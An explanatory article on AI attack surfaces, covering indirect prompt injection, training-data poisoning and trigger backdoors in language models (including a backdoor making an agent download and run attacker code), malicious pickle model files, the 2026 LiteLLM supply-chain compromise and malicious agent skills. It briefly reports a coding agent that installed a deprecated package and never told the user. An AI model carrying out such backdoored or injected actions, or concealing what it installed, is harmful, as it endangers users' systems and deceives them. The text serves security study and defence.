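# Attack surfaces of AI systems, from training data to plug-ins and tools

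## What an AI system is made of and where it can be attacked

The attack surface of an AI system is the set of points where an adversary can put something into the system, take something out of it or change its behaviour. An attack vector is one route through that surface. Both terms come from ordinary computer security. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards for that field, defines an *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. *Glossary* (Kohnfelder, Heymann and Miller, 2022) defines an adversary as anyone who carries out or plans activities harmful to a protected system.

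Security professionals disagree about what counts as part of an attack surface. *Attack surface definitions* quotes one definition that covers technical features, such as open network sockets, and another that includes all the code, interfaces, services and practices available to users. The broader definition is more useful for AI systems. A list of an office AI assistant's open sockets would omit the inbox, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can get text to the model by emailing that employee.

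Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, is older than chatbots. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of these attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first attacks through corrupted training data to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. They counted more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, focused on agents, for comment. The 2025 taxonomy leaves conventional attacks, such as breaking into the server that hosts a model, to conventional cybersecurity. An AI system's attack surface includes both kinds, because an attacker has no reason to use only one.

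### Predictive AI, generative AI and agents

Predictive AI outputs a label, a score or a forecast. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that predictive systems still made up the majority of industrial applications. A spam filter, for example, is trained on messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and it then assigns one of those labels to each new message. An attacker can tamper with the training examples, alter a new message so that the filter mislabels it, or query the filter to learn how it works. The filter can still only label messages, so any further damage depends on what people and other software do with a wrong label. That damage can be serious, for example when a car's software labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

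Generative AI outputs text, images, audio or code. Whether a system counts as generative or predictive depends partly on how it is used, since a language model can also do predictive tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable.

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. NIST's 2025 glossary refers to programs that "undertake self-directed actions in service of a larger, externally-specified goal". *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes an agent, whose model output determines the next step during the run, from a fixed workflow, whose steps a programmer ordered beforehand. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next, and argues that input and output filters suffice for a model that keeps none.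 This understates the risk to plain chatbots, because attackers look for inputs that filters miss. The survey is more convincing when it argues that memory, planning and tools each give an attacker a target that a plain chatbot lacks.

### One turn of an agent

The example from here on is an office assistant, an agent that a company gives its employees. It reads their mail and shared files, searches the web, keeps notes between sessions and uses a third-party calendar tool. An employee asks it to find a supplier's latest proposal and book a call with the supplier for next week. The assistant then works as follows.

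1. An ordinary program, which Wibowo and Polyzos call the orchestrator, assembles a text. It usually begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The orchestrator adds a description of each tool (its name, its purpose, the parameters it accepts), the notes from earlier sessions and the employee's message. It may also fetch stored documents that seem relevant and add those, a practice with the name retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
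2. Software converts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. The result is the context window, the single sequence of tokens that the model reads before it produces its next output.
3. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation until the output is complete. That output is either text for the employee or a tool call, a piece of structured output that other software executes. Here it is a request to search the mailbox for the supplier's name.
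4. The orchestrator recognises the tool call and executes it with the permissions of the employee's account. The model has opened no mailbox. It has produced a string of characters, and a conventional program has acted on that string.
5. The result, which is the full text of the supplier's mails, goes into the sequence after the tool call. The process returns to step 3. The next output may be a calendar booking, and the one after that a short message to tell the employee the time of the call.

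If C₀ is the starting sequence, y₁ the first tool call and r₁ its result, the model next reads C₁ = C₀ + y₁ + r₁, where + joins texts end to end. Each further call adds to the sequence in the same way, and each new output depends on the whole sequence.

By the time the assistant books the call, the sequence contains text from the developer, the employee, the maker of the calendar tool, the supplier and perhaps the owner of a web page. A trust boundary is any point where text or control passes between parties that the company trusts to different degrees. Vassilev and colleagues describe an agent as combining two practices that are each risky on their own, letting software act on a model's output and putting outside material into the model's input. The loop connects them, so a sentence in a supplier's email can affect which program runs next.

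### Why the sequence has no enforced border

A human secretary would easily recognize the employee's request as an instruction and the supplier's mail as material to read, but the context window has no mechanism for keeping the two apart. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels, so an attacker can put instructions where the developer expected data.

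Databases once had a similar problem, which engineers solved with a separation between commands and data that language models lack. Most applications query databases in a language called SQL. A careless application builds its command by pasting in whatever a visitor has typed into a form. The database parses the combined text, so a visitor who types SQL syntax can change the command, an attack called SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command with a blank in it, and the database receives the visitor's text separately, as a value for the blank. The value can't alter the command because the database has already parsed it.

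A parameterized database query takes the command and the value as separate inputs, execute(command, value), whereas a language model takes all its text as one input, p(next token | all tokens so far). A developer therefore can't confine a supplier's email to a separate input.

Developers try to separate instructions from outside text by labelling that text and by training models to give the developer's instructions priority over anything elsewhere that looks like an instruction. These measures can make an attack less likely to work, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency that some other wording may overcome. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls these efforts an overlay on a technology that makes no such distinction internally.

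The two government bodies differ over comparing the weakness to the one behind SQL injection. Vassilev and colleagues call the two similar, while David C considers the comparison dangerous. The cause is much the same in both cases, since commands are mixed with untrusted text. David C is concerned with the remedy. Database engineers have a complete one and developers of agents have none, but he worries that people with experience of web security will assume that one exists. By his account, SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to rely on SQL without protection, and he fears that companies will repeat the pattern with language models.

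David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy, but David C thinks the designer of an agent must plan for one that stays confusable. He rightly hedges this claim, since it is based on how current models work and is not a proof about every possible model. His argument rules out any guarantee that depends on the wording of a prompt, but it doesn't establish how often attacks succeed against a particular system, which only tests can do.

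A context window is also finite, so when a session outgrows it, the orchestrator has to cut or summarise something. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that the cut may remove safety instructions from the beginning of the sequence, and that an attacker can cause this deliberately with a long, harmless-looking conversation. They recommend that developers pin these instructions. Pinning keeps them in the sequence but gives them no more force than they had before.

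### What attackers want, know and control

Security engineers traditionally sort attacks by what they damage. An attack on confidentiality extracts secrets, such as the contents of a shared file or the model's parameters. (Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" for both.) An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants, as when the assistant gives the employee a false summary of the supplier's prices. An attack on availability keeps people from getting timely answers, perhaps with inputs that force the model to compute for a very long time.

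A fourth goal is to misuse the system's powers. NIST's taxonomy has a narrower category, misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around restrictions that the owner has placed on a generative model. An agent can be misused for more than writing text. If an outsider gets the office assistant to send fraudulent invoices from an employee's account, the outsider has used the employee's identity and the company's mail server. Vassilev and colleagues count the manipulation of tool calls under integrity, which is defensible because the system then does what the attacker wants. But a separate heading draws attention to the permissions that made the fraud possible.

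Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's interior and works through the interfaces open to any user. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge of a commercial system, but researchers assume it to test a defence against the worst case. Such testing is important because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers can sometimes give, and most defences are relied on because they seem to work.

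An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. For generative systems, the 2025 taxonomy distinguishes control over training data, control over the model's parameters, the ability to send queries, and control over resources that the model will read, such as web pages and documents. Someone who emails the office has only the last of these. They have no login, have never seen the system prompt and may never see an answer. Against a spam filter, they could at most cause a wrong label, but an agent generates its next tool call from a sequence that includes their message.

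### Eight entry points in the office assistant

The office assistant has eight entry points, in the order in which data passes through the system.

1. Training data. The developer trained the model on text from the public web and on judgements from many human raters. Anyone who contributed to either had some influence on the model before the company bought it.
2. Model files, software packages and servers. The model's parameters sit in a file, libraries by other programmers load that file, and a server runs the result. An attacker who replaces or alters any of these need not argue with the model at all.
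3. Queries to the model. Everyone with a login can send questions and collect the answers, and a patient questioner may learn things about the model or its training data that its owner meant to keep private.
4. Text the model reads. Mails, shared files and web pages can carry indirect prompt injection, that is, instructions that an attacker plants in content which a model reads on a user's behalf.
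5. Plug-ins and tool descriptions. The maker of the calendar tool writes the description that goes into the context window, often by way of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools.
6. Tool execution and permissions. The orchestrator opens files and sends mail with the employee's rights, and it does so for a manipulated tool call as readily as for an honest one.
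7. The model's output. The employee's browser displays the answer, and other software may turn it into part of a web page or into a command that runs without anyone looking at it.
8. Memory, retrieval and other agents. The assistant rereads its own notes in later sessions, fetches passages from stored documents, and may exchange messages with a supplier's scheduling agent.

One attack may pass through several of these points. A stranger's email comes in at point 4, and if the model follows an instruction in it, a file may leave the company at point 6. The assistant may also record something from the email in its notes, at point 8, and act on it weeks later in a session about another subject. Chu's three "production incidents" include a case of delayed action through notes that began with a web document instead of an email. Chu gives no date or system name, so the case is better evidence of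 a possible mechanism than of a known event. The assistant may have permission for every action in such a chain, so a check that looks at each action separately may find nothing wrong.

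## Attacks through training data

In a data poisoning attack, someone changes a model's behaviour by inserting or altering training data. The model in the office assistant was trained in three stages, and people other than its developer wrote much of the data for each. In pretraining, the developer trained it to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents, mostly from the public web. Fine-tuning used a far smaller set of sample requests with good answers, which developers often collect from outside contractors. In the last stage, human raters compared answers, and the developer trained the model to give answers like the ones they preferred.

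### The attacker's problem

Let D be the clean training data, P the attacker's poison and θ the model's parameters. Training looks for the parameters that minimise a loss L, a number that measures how badly the model fits its data. The attacker has a different loss, A, which is low when the finished model misbehaves in the way they want. Their problem is:

choose P, with at most k documents, to minimise A(θ_P), where θ_P minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

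The attacker chooses only the poison P, which affects A only through the developer's training run. Finding an exact solution would require retraining the model for every candidate P, using data and settings that most developers keep secret. In practice, attackers have to design the poison by guesswork or with small models of their own.

Poisoning attacks differ in how much they reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Indiscriminate poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, makes the model worse in general. An attacker could do this to a spam filter by marking thousands of legitimate messages as spam, a method that the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists as label flipping. Targeted poisoning affects a few chosen inputs. For example, the filter might let one fraudster's messages through and otherwise work as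 before.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model do what an attacker wants when a chosen trigger appears in its input. On all other inputs, the model is meant to behave normally. This makes backdoors hard to find, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger will test the model without it.

For indiscriminate poisoning, the damage seems to depend on the poisoned share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, 2026) trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether their data contained poison. They then compared the models' perplexity on clean documents. Perplexity is roughly a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Their results fit Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity and ε is the poisoned share. If C and a stay fixed, doubling the total data while keeping the amount of poison the same divides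 Δ by 2^a.

The fitted exponent a was not a whole number. It should be 2 near the minimum of a smooth loss, because a small share ε of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, which raises the loss by about ε². Halder and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from data in which rare examples carry much of the information. The exponent also varied with model size and training time, so their numbers cannot be applied directly to a commercial model.

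### Ways into a training set

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do so at the time.

The first attack used expired domains. Because of cost, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many image datasets publish links and captions without the images, so each user downloads the images separately. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such datasets. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images.

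The researchers also bought some of the domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. The logs showed more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the possible effect, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model put a chosen image into the category they had picked.

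The second route used Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, and the program that made the snapshots visited articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article shortly before the program reached it, and the snapshot would keep the edit even after volunteers removed it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated from the site's edit history that this "frontrunning" could poison up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents. They made no edits, and they expected bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below that figure. They also searched two image datasets for signs that someone had used the expired-domain route, and found none.

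Wikipedia is a small part of a modern training set, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections, which exist all over the web. They multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the 181,857 pages that they scanned in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments that they inserted into stored copies of such pages were still there after software had extracted the plain text.
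- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training set.

An estimated 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries to poison end up as poisoned documents in the training set. An attacker who wants 250 such documents therefore has to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. The success rate may be lower on sites that block bots, and other developers filter their data differently. The same analysis ruled out poisoning through online advertisements, because their text doesn't appear in what the crawler saves.

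Fine-tuning sets and feedback are smaller targets, and an attacker needs access to them, for example as a contractor or as a volunteer on a project that accepts examples from the public. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a backdoor through the human ratings that developers use to train a model's preferences. If a developer also trains on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, anyone with an account can have a small influence on the model.

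### The near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer because they train on more text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 0.1% of the usual training text is 260 million tokens, far more than most attackers could place. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that an attack needs a set percentage of the data by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their clean data grew.

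The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to vary the amount of clean data without changing the model size. They tested each setup with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the data, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

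The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger, a short invented tag. Every poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, and the models still wrote coherent text without the trigger.

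The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That was about 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens. It was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times as high for the smallest.

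Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of poisoned examples by clean text. The attacker probably also benefits because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned examples.

Further experiments suggest that the result probably extends beyond gibberish. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Similar-looking phrases rarely set off the switch. When they planted a backdoor while fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little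 difference.

These results don't show that 250 web pages are enough to take over a commercial assistant. The experiments didn't include models larger than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is easy to teach and of little use to an attacker. The backdoors also have to persist through the later stages of training. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, and Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through fine-tuning.

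### Harmful actions and later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both whether a backdoor could cause a harmful action and whether it would survive further training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

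The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant carried out the attack. Others stated the rule as a technical fact, such as in a forum answer or a note about a software update. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which an employee there might type without suspecting anything.

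The largest agent issued the harmful command on 92.7% of test prompts with the file-path trigger and the factual documents, 3.2% with the sample conversations, and 10.5% with the rare characters and the factual documents. These figures overstate how reliably the attack works, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if at least one run produced the command, though an attacker may only need to succeed once. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of runs, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

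The clean training did almost nothing to remove the file-path backdoor, which succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage of fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last. This is good evidence that developers can't rely on later training to clean up a poisoned model. The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the next and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but those models are orders of magnitude larger than the ones they tested.

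The harmful command required far more poison than gibberish did. In this experiment, 0.1% of the training data was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare-character trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that were enough to produce gibberish in a model three times the size. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so both numbers are noisy. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment also can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters for a behaviour like this.

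Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size when they planted a preference for one brand over another, without a trigger. The preference survived fine-tuning better in the smaller model. With 0.1% poison, their 65-million-parameter model favoured the chosen brand 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model, and still 7.4 points more often after fine-tuning. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the effect fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning affects how a model compares and recommends things but never shows it a secret trigger. Survival seems to depend on what the attacker plants, so a result for one behaviour is weak evidence about another.

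### Provenance checks and their cost

Provenance checks establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Carlini and colleagues recommended cryptographic hashes to defend against attacks through expired domains. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash with each link, and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match its hash. Several maintainers adopted this defense.

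Checking downloaded images against their original hashes catches every image swapped after the maintainer computed the hashes, but it also rejects many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Website owners often resize and re-encode pictures, so a strict check would discard about 62% of the surviving images. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can craft images to fool it.

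For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed taking snapshots of pages in random order, or adding a waiting period in which trusted moderators can undo bad edits before release. They estimated that extending this period from five minutes to a day would let volunteers catch 90% of vandalism instead of 50%. Neither a hash nor a delay does much about a malicious comment that was on the page when the crawler first arrived and that no moderator objects to. A matching hash is evidence that a file hasn't changed, but the file may have been malicious from the start.

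### What filters miss

Developers already filter web text for quality, but those filters are designed to detect bad writing, not attacks. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments. The filters removed most of the poison because they remove most pages with comments. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed crude poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, but developers would also lose a good deal of honest text.

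Filters built to find poison have done poorly even on small datasets. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. Most filter configurations caught none of the poison. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding all the poison with no false alarms, and still missed more than half of the poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) includes a test that is harder for the attacker because the defender knows the exact method and target. Overall, the paper concludes that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data.

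Because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant, a filter that removes only some of them is less useful. If 250 documents are enough and a filter removes 90% of the poison, the attacker can plant 2,500. Factual documents like those of Hu and colleagues are also harder to detect, since they contain no sample conversation and, with the file-path trigger, no strange characters.

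Other defences reduce the influence of suspicious examples during training, or use a small clean dataset to examine the finished model afterwards. Hu and colleagues put more trust in checking an agent's commands before they run, since this type of backdoor has to issue a command to do any harm. That check would not catch a planted opinion, which takes effect through the text of an answer.

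## Attacks through model files, software packages and servers

Malicious code in a model file or package can run as soon as someone loads or installs it, whereas poisoned training data is useful to an attacker only if its effects survive training. The office assistant's model, the libraries that load it and the extensions employees add to the assistant come largely from public sites where almost anyone can upload files.

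### Why loading a model can run code

In a computer's memory, a trained model is a structure of Python objects that hold large arrays of numbers. To share the model, a developer saves this structure to a file, and the recipient's computer rebuilds it. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. PyTorch, one of the main machine learning frameworks, adopted pickle as its official format in 2018. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) says this effectively made pickle the industry standard.

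A pickle file is a small program, and loading the file runs it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this process.

1. A simple virtual machine inside Python reads the file's instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack. Many of the instructions only create plain values, such as a number or a piece of text.
2. Some instructions give the name of a Python function. The virtual machine imports that function and puts it on the stack.
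3. Other instructions call the function, with inputs that also come from the file, and put the result on the stack.
4. When the program ends, Python takes the object on top of the stack as the loaded model.

Steps 2 and 3 have a legitimate purpose. Some objects need a special function to rebuild them, for example one that reads the model's parameters from a second file, and pickle lets a programmer record which function to call. But pickle doesn't restrict which function that is, so an attacker can name one that passes a command to the operating system. The command runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the model. It runs before the model produces any output, so testing the model's behaviour doesn't prevent the attack.

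Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, released a safer format called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, which lists the name and data type of each array. The arrays follow as raw numbers. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* that the format cannot hold function calls or the model's architecture. The loader only has to copy numbers into memory.

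The architecture must then come from somewhere else, usually a library on the user's machine, and that library is code too. Safetensors also doesn't check what the numbers encode. A model with a backdoor like the ones Hu and colleagues trained would load from a safetensors file without warning and still have the backdoor.

Pickle remains common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Many repositories offered both formats because developers had kept the pickle file when they added a safetensors version. A Hugging Face tool converts models to safetensors and proposes the new file to their owners, but Casey and colleagues found that most owners ignored the proposal. Pickle is less of a problem for large language models, because the big developers now generally publish theirs as safetensors or in GGUF,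 another format without known dangerous operations. However, people who fine-tune those models sometimes add a pickle file, for example to record their training settings.

PyTorch's default loader now lets a pickle file call only functions on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that this loader would block. Some libraries turn this restriction off so that their own models will work, which leaves their users to rely on scanners.

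### What scans of model hubs have found

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites two large scans of Hugging Face. One found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, or roughly one in 8,400. The other found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The samples and detectors differed, so neither figure is a good estimate for the whole site. The smaller scan probably missed many malicious models, since its detector overlooked 40 of 84 known malicious models, some of them made for testing, when Kellas and colleagues ran it on them. Researchers have found malicious models on the site that stole credentials or gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

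Malicious models are so rare that false alarms are a larger practical problem than missed detections. ModelScan, another scanner in the same test, missed 9 of the 84 malicious models and wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless ones. At those rates, a scan of 760,000 models that include 91 malicious ones would catch about 81 of them and raise about 48,000 false alarms. The harmless test models came from 16 libraries, some with unusual loading code, so the real number of false alarms might be much lower. Still, a hub that blocked every flagged model would block mostly harmless ones. Hugging Face instead displays a warning and lets users decide, but Liu and colleagues doubt that most users know enough to do so.

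Most scanners compare the functions in a file with a list of dangerous ones. Such a list can't be complete, because many ordinary Python functions can call a dangerous function indirectly. Liu and colleagues built malicious files that existing scanners failed to flag. Pradhan and colleagues did the same, and one of their files also got through PyTorch's restricted loader.

Lists of permitted functions work better, but they also block some harmless models. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, which predates that last result, PyTorch's loader blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of the 252 harmless ones. Their own tool, PickleBall, reads the source code of the library that made a model, works out which functions that library's models need and permits only those. It also blocked all 84 malicious models, along with 51 harmless ones. Where a safetensors version exists, using it is simpler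 than either approach.

### The March 2026 compromises

A package is a bundle of code that programmers can install with one command. Most Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from one called npm. Installing a package also installs the packages it needs to work, called its dependencies, and their dependencies in turn. Any of them can run code on the user's machine.

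LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single gateway to more than 100 language model providers. It is an attractive target because companies must give it a key for each provider they use. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack on LiteLLM to a campaign that began on 19 March 2026, when attackers compromised Trivy, a free program that scans software for vulnerabilities. The attackers then spread a worm through npm and tampered with products from Checkmarx, a maker of security tools.

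LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes new versions. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the compromised Trivy exposed an access token. On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, and three days later they did the same to a package of the communications company Telnyx. According to SiliconANGLE's (2026) account of research by the security company Forcepoint, the attackers never broke into LiteLLM's source code repository. Reviewing the public source code would therefore not have revealed the attack.

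The malicious code collected credentials and files and sent them to a remote server. According to an NHS Digital alert, the code ran every time Python started in the affected environment, even if no program used LiteLLM, and could survive a reboot.

Accounts of the exposure differ. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital gives an upload time of 10:39 UTC and a quarantine time of 13:38, about three hours later. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), a summary in an incident database, puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000. An AI system wrote the summary, so both that figure and the number of organizations in the title need confirmation.

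Mandiant, Google's incident response business, worked on supply chain compromises from that month and links them to a group it tracks as UNC6780 and others call TeamPCP. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, Mandiant found that the group stole proprietary AI data and credentials for AI services. The group also tried prompt injection against coding assistants and against security scanners built on language models.

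Telnyx responded by adopting PyPI's trusted publishing, which, as Akamai explains, eliminates long-lived credentials that a thief could reuse. LiteLLM's developers built a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced the first clean version from it on 30 March. Less than seven months later, attackers got into the company's release pipeline again. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues report in *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised* (2026) that the version of 21 October contained credential-stealing malware, and that the attackers had to compromise several things in sequence to publish it. The better defences may have made the second attack harder.

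### Pinned versions and what they leave open

The standard precaution is to pin a package, which means fixing the exact version to install. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, repeats LiteLLM's statement that customers who ran its official, ready-made container were safe in March because the container pinned its dependencies.

Pinning a package to one version doesn't pin the packages it depends on. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server, a program that connects an AI assistant to other tools, at the security company Corelight. Its configuration named one fixed version, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed, including the one for cryptography. The launcher had ignored the project's own list of exact versions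 and fetched the current versions each time it rebuilt the environment, about once every two days.

If a malicious dependency is available for three hours, a machine that rebuilds every 48 hours, at times unrelated to the attack, has roughly a 3/48, or 6%, chance of rebuilding during that window. For a 40-minute window, the chance is about 1.4%. Among a thousand such machines, roughly 14 to 60 would install the malware even though their owners had changed nothing.

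Corelight then froze five servers by installing every package once from a list with cryptographic hashes. The servers started 457 times in the next two weeks, and their packages never changed. But frozen software receives no security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

AI coding agents add another difficulty because they often choose which package to install. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) notes that language models sometimes invent package names, and that an attacker can register such a name and wait for an agent to install it. Models also suggest outdated names. The security company Glow studied coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98% of them, the name seems to have come from the model's training data, according to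 Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). Glow selected only sessions with this problem, so the 98% doesn't measure how often it occurs. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a notice that its owner had deprecated it, installed it anyway and never told the user.

### Agent skills

A skill is an installable folder of instructions and scripts that an agent uses to do a particular task, such as preparing a monthly sales report. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), a skill usually contains a text file called SKILL.md, scripts that the agent can run, and any supporting files. An attacker can put ordinary malware in the scripts. They can also write harmful instructions in plain English for the agent to carry out with the user's permissions.

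Many skills for OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, come from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found OpenClaw skills posing as legitimate automation packages that contained backdoors (hidden ways into a computer, unrelated to training), password stealers and remote access tools. *MalSkillBench* (2026) later classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they mostly came from a few large campaigns, with payloads already familiar from malicious packages. A few were more specific to agents. One used the agent itself to keep its code running from session to session, where older malware would have used the operating system's scheduler.

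Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely, largely because people count different things. The marketplaces' own scanners mark 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory, according to *Context Matters* (2026). The security company Snyk audited about 4,000 skills and found at least one security flaw in 36.82% of them, but a flaw may be no worse than careless handling of a password. Snyk's reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads in the same audit.

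Larger studies that confirmed which skills were malicious found lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious from their behaviour. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the activity, and the platforms removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. In *MalSkills* (2026), a detector flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and two researchers examined each flagged skill by hand and confirmed 400 as malicious. These are minimum figures, since nobody examined the skills that the detectors did not flag. They suggest that a skill chosen at random is very unlikely to be malicious, though users don't choose at random and attackers advertise their skills.

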